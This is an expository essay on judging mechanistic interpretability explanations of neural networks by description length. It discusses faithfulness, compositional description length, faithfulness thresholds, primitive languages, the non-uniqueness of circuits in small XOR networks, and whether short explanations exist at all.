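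The paper uses this network to show how circuit searches can fail. Removing either of the first two units changes the output for positive *x*, so a search that removes one unit at a time keeps both, even though removing both together changes nothing. Whether the circuit should include these units depends on whether we want to know what is enough to produce the behaviour or what the network actually does.

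Training can also produce roundabout methods. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), one part of a network trained on modular addition uses numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is a far shorter description, and nobody could guess the integration from the network's answers. ARC made the same point about its circuit of logic gates, for which MDL selects "always TRUE".

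Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. For an input of −3, the three hidden units have the values 0, 0 and −3. The explanation "it copies its input" gives the right output, so it is behaviourally faithful, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it gives no values for the first two units.

Explanatory faithfulness is not enough either. A complete record of the network's calculations matches every activation exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who call this the straightforward explanation in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider it valid but poor because it compresses nothing. Being short is also not enough, since a zip file is short but unreadable.

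### Explaining every component

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to make explanatory faithfulness part of the score. They treat a network as a wiring diagram together with the function that each component computes. They then split the number of bits needed to convey what the network computes:

description length = complexity + faithfulness

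Complexity is the length of the explanation. The faithfulness term is the length of the corrections needed to turn the behaviour the explanation describes into the network's real behaviour, so it is zero for a perfectly faithful explanation. The two terms together form a two-part code with the explanation as the model.

An additional condition, compositional faithfulness, requires that we can reconstruct the function each component computes from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. This excludes empty labels such as "a mathematical function". It also excludes "it copies its input", because we couldn't reconstruct the two ReLU units from that. If we can reconstruct every component exactly, we can connect the reconstructions to recover the whole network's behaviour. With a tolerance above zero, small errors in many components could add up, as they did in the short proofs about small transformers.

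This protection also has a gap. Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to rebuild a network from simpler parts before they explain it. In the strict version, each original component must correspond to new parts that compute the same function. In the relaxed version, which they expect people to use, only the overall output has to stay close to the original. The relaxed version would let us replace the roundabout network with a single copying unit, explain that unit perfectly, and never mention the other two.

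The best reply to the first objection is to compress the hidden activations as well as the outputs. The explanation "it copies its input" then leaves us to list the values of two units for every input. Adding "the first two units compute ReLU" takes a few bits once and makes that list unnecessary. The shortest total description then includes the mechanism, as far as the activations reveal it. Different calculations can still produce identical activations, so the data may also need to include the results of interventions on the network.

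### Does a faithfulness threshold deal with noise?

Gauderis and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers shouldn't minimise the sum of a complexity term and a faithfulness term, as ordinary MDL does. Statisticians trade one against the other because their data are noisy, but we know a network's weights exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose that the user first decide how faithful an explanation must be, and then look for the least complex one that meets this threshold.

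A network can contain accidents of training, such as interference weights, even when we can measure it without error. Suppose a mechanism accounts for 90% of the variance in a network's outputs and takes 100 bits to describe. Interference accounts for the other 10% and takes 1,000 bits, spread evenly over that 10%. If we choose the shortest explanation that reaches a threshold of variance explained, it takes 100 bits at 90%, 600 bits at 95% and 1,100 bits at 100%. At the two higher thresholds, most of the explanation describes interference, and the procedure gives us no way to tell. At 80%, the explanation could leave out part of the mechanism.

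The threshold doesn't control what the explanation describes either. The least complex explanation includes whatever reduces the error most per bit, even if it's an accident. If we measure error on the weights, for example, a strong but useless connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" would enter the explanation early.

A single threshold therefore hides the overfitting problem. To see it, we can repeat the search at many thresholds and plot the results, which gives something like Kolmogorov's curve. In the example, each of the first 100 bits explains 0.9% of the variance and each later bit explains 0.01%, so the curve bends sharply where the mechanism ends. The connections in Turner and colleagues' small transformer suggest that the curve for a real network may have no such bend.

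Another option is to change the error measure, which Gauderis and colleagues also let the user choose. If the explanation only has to predict new text as well as the network does, it can omit interference that makes the network's predictions worse. In that case, separating structure from noise depends mostly on the choice of measure.

Some threshold below complete faithfulness does seem unavoidable for large systems. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, up to logarithmic terms,

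length of a completely faithful explanation + surprise ≥ complexity of the task

The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into a correct output. The surprise is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the AI system gives to that output. If the complexity is a million bits and the surprise is 200,000 bits, any completely faithful explanation takes at least about 800,000 bits, which is too long for anyone to absorb. This holds even if the explanation is faithful only to the system's behaviour, because the proof only requires it to give the right output probabilities. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application.

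Tightening the threshold can also make an explanation much longer. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives an upper bound on the complexity needed to approximate a smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error of δ. The bound grows roughly as (1/δ)ᵈ, so with ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise. They think the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more than someone who only wants to steer it roughly.

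### Length depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity is supposed to make the choice of language unimportant, because a program written in one language can run in any other if we add an interpreter. If an interpreter for language A takes 10,000 bits in language B, the shortest description of anything is at most 10,000 bits longer in B than in A. This maximum difference is called the invariance constant. Suppose the interpreter in the other direction also takes 10,000 bits. An explanation that is more than 20,000 bits shorter than its rival in A is also shorter in B, but if the gap is smaller, the order can reverse.

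A difference of 20,000 bits hardly matters when a description of activations takes hundreds of millions of bits. But explanations that people can understand are usually short. ARC's account of its ten-parameter network contains about 40 bits of surprise. At that scale, a rival explanation that was 10 bits shorter would be better only if we had already agreed on the description language.

In practice, the disagreement is about primitives, the operations that an explanation may use without defining them. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The first repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the second takes the remainder after division. To get from 48 and 18 to 12 and 18, the first subtracts 18 twice, while the second takes a single step. If taking remainders is a primitive,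 the second version is shorter. It also fits more programs, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. A network that subtracts would therefore get the shorter explanation, which is true but omits the subtraction.

Researchers haven't agreed on which primitives an explanation may use. If we allow any program, the shortest explanation may be as unreadable as a zip file. If we allow only SAE features, we assume that features are sparse and linear, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note. They also distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length given what we already know, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently, as sparsity and description length did for feature splitting. They consider it an open question which measure is right for interpretability.

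Gauderis and colleagues divide complexity into two parts, representation and interpretation, and call the total the compositional description length. Representation complexity covers the wiring and the components, and we can calculate it once we have chosen a code. Interpretation complexity covers relating the components to human concepts, so it depends on the reader. Rebuilding a network from simpler parts improves the explanation only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. For example, if representation complexity falls from 1,000 bits to 700 while interpretation complexity rises from 200 to 600, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300, and the rebuilt network is harder to explain despite its shorter description.

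Nobody knows how to calculate the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to components we expect to be easy to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. They prove that compression always helps if the code ranks networks by how hard they are for people to understand. That is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding such a code. Their hope that one exists draws on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the arguments for this conjecture to future work.

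### Weighing several virtues

Since simplicity is so hard to define, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend judging explanations by several virtues, which they take from the philosophy of science. Besides simplicity and accuracy, these include:

- **Fruitfulness:** the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they made it.
- **Co-explanation:** how much better the explanation predicts observations together than one at a time. If a coin lands on heads ten times and we explain that it always lands the same way, each toss alone still has a probability of one half. Together the ten tosses also have a probability of one half, compared with 2⁻¹⁰ if we multiply the separate probabilities. The difference is nine bits.
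- **Being hard to vary:** no small edit to the explanation increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Being hard to vary is closely related to MDL. Log accuracy minus complexity is the negative of a two-part code's length, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit shortens the code. That doesn't rule out overfitting, because the total length stayed almost the same when we moved the positions of two flipped digits into the model of a string. Fruitfulness does distinguish the two models, because one that requires flips at digits 6 and 23 gives the next string a probability of zero if its flips are elsewhere.

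Using several virtues also gives researchers more freedom to favour the explanation they already like. Virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let the user decide how to weigh them. Their framework is more useful for finding neglected questions. They point out, for instance, that researchers usually study each task's circuit separately, even when two tasks share components.

Shared components also suggest the best reply to the objection about language. If many explanations use the same language, we define its primitives only once. A library of primitives that takes 10,000 bits then adds 10 bits to each of 1,000 explanations. If someone designed a language to make a single explanation look short, the whole library would count toward that explanation's length.

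### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can pass the same tests for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and it is small enough for researchers to try every circuit.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways per circuit to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

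They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

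These counts include circuits of different sizes, so preferring short explanations would eliminate many of them. But Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. Counting bits supports their doubt, since an extra node in such a small network adds only a few bits, which is weak evidence for the shorter explanation.

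We can also measure the ambiguity in bits. Picking one of 45,543 explanations takes about 15.5 bits. If all of them were equally short and fit the network equally well, those bits would describe our choice, not the network. It would be better to report only what the explanations have in common.

The same problem has occurred in larger studies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published explanations of the same model that both appeared valid, although their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

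### When are two explanations the same?

Defenders can reply that many of these explanations are different descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides some evidence for this. It compared 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of copying from earlier in the text, where the answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. Circuits found using rare tokens looked different from those found using common ones. But the connections specific to one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

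Other circuits are less interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that defensible changes to the analysis produced circuits that functioned differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

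In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks' interpretations are equivalent, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it was made from or the other network. The score is 0 if variants are always closer to their original network, and 1 if they are closer to it only half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable.

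One test of the method used six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect object identification task, the average was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

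Equivalence still depends on the level of detail. All six algorithms are equivalent if we describe each as "a function that checks a list", but hardly any two networks are equivalent if we describe them weight by weight. Sun and Toneva therefore have to fix a level of abstraction first, which again requires choosing a language.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different entities but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any of several equally good explanations will do. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes still has to choose between them.

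### Does a short explanation exist at all?

Seiller argues that most programs have no short explanation. An algorithm counts as succinct if its size is at most some function of the program's size that grows more slowly than that size. As programs get longer, the share with a succinct algorithm tends to zero.

As with random strings, most long programs have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. If each description yields one program, fewer than one in 2⁸⁹⁹ of all 1,000-bit programs has a description of up to 100 bits.

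One algorithm can have many implementations, so a short description might cover many networks. Suppose a network is specified by 1,000 bits, and 700 of them can vary freely without affecting its algorithm. Each description then covers 2⁷⁰⁰ networks, but fewer than one network in 2¹⁹⁹ has a description of at most 100 bits. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm.

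But trained networks aren't typical of all possible networks. Most strings are incompressible too, yet ordinary text compresses well because people don't choose characters at random. Training also selects some weights over others, and the fall in complexity during grokking suggests that it can favour weights with short descriptions. The counting argument still means that researchers have to show, rather than assume, that a particular network has a short algorithm. In a language model, such an algorithm could explain at most part of what the network does, because the model also stores many unrelated facts that can't be described much more briefly than by listing them.
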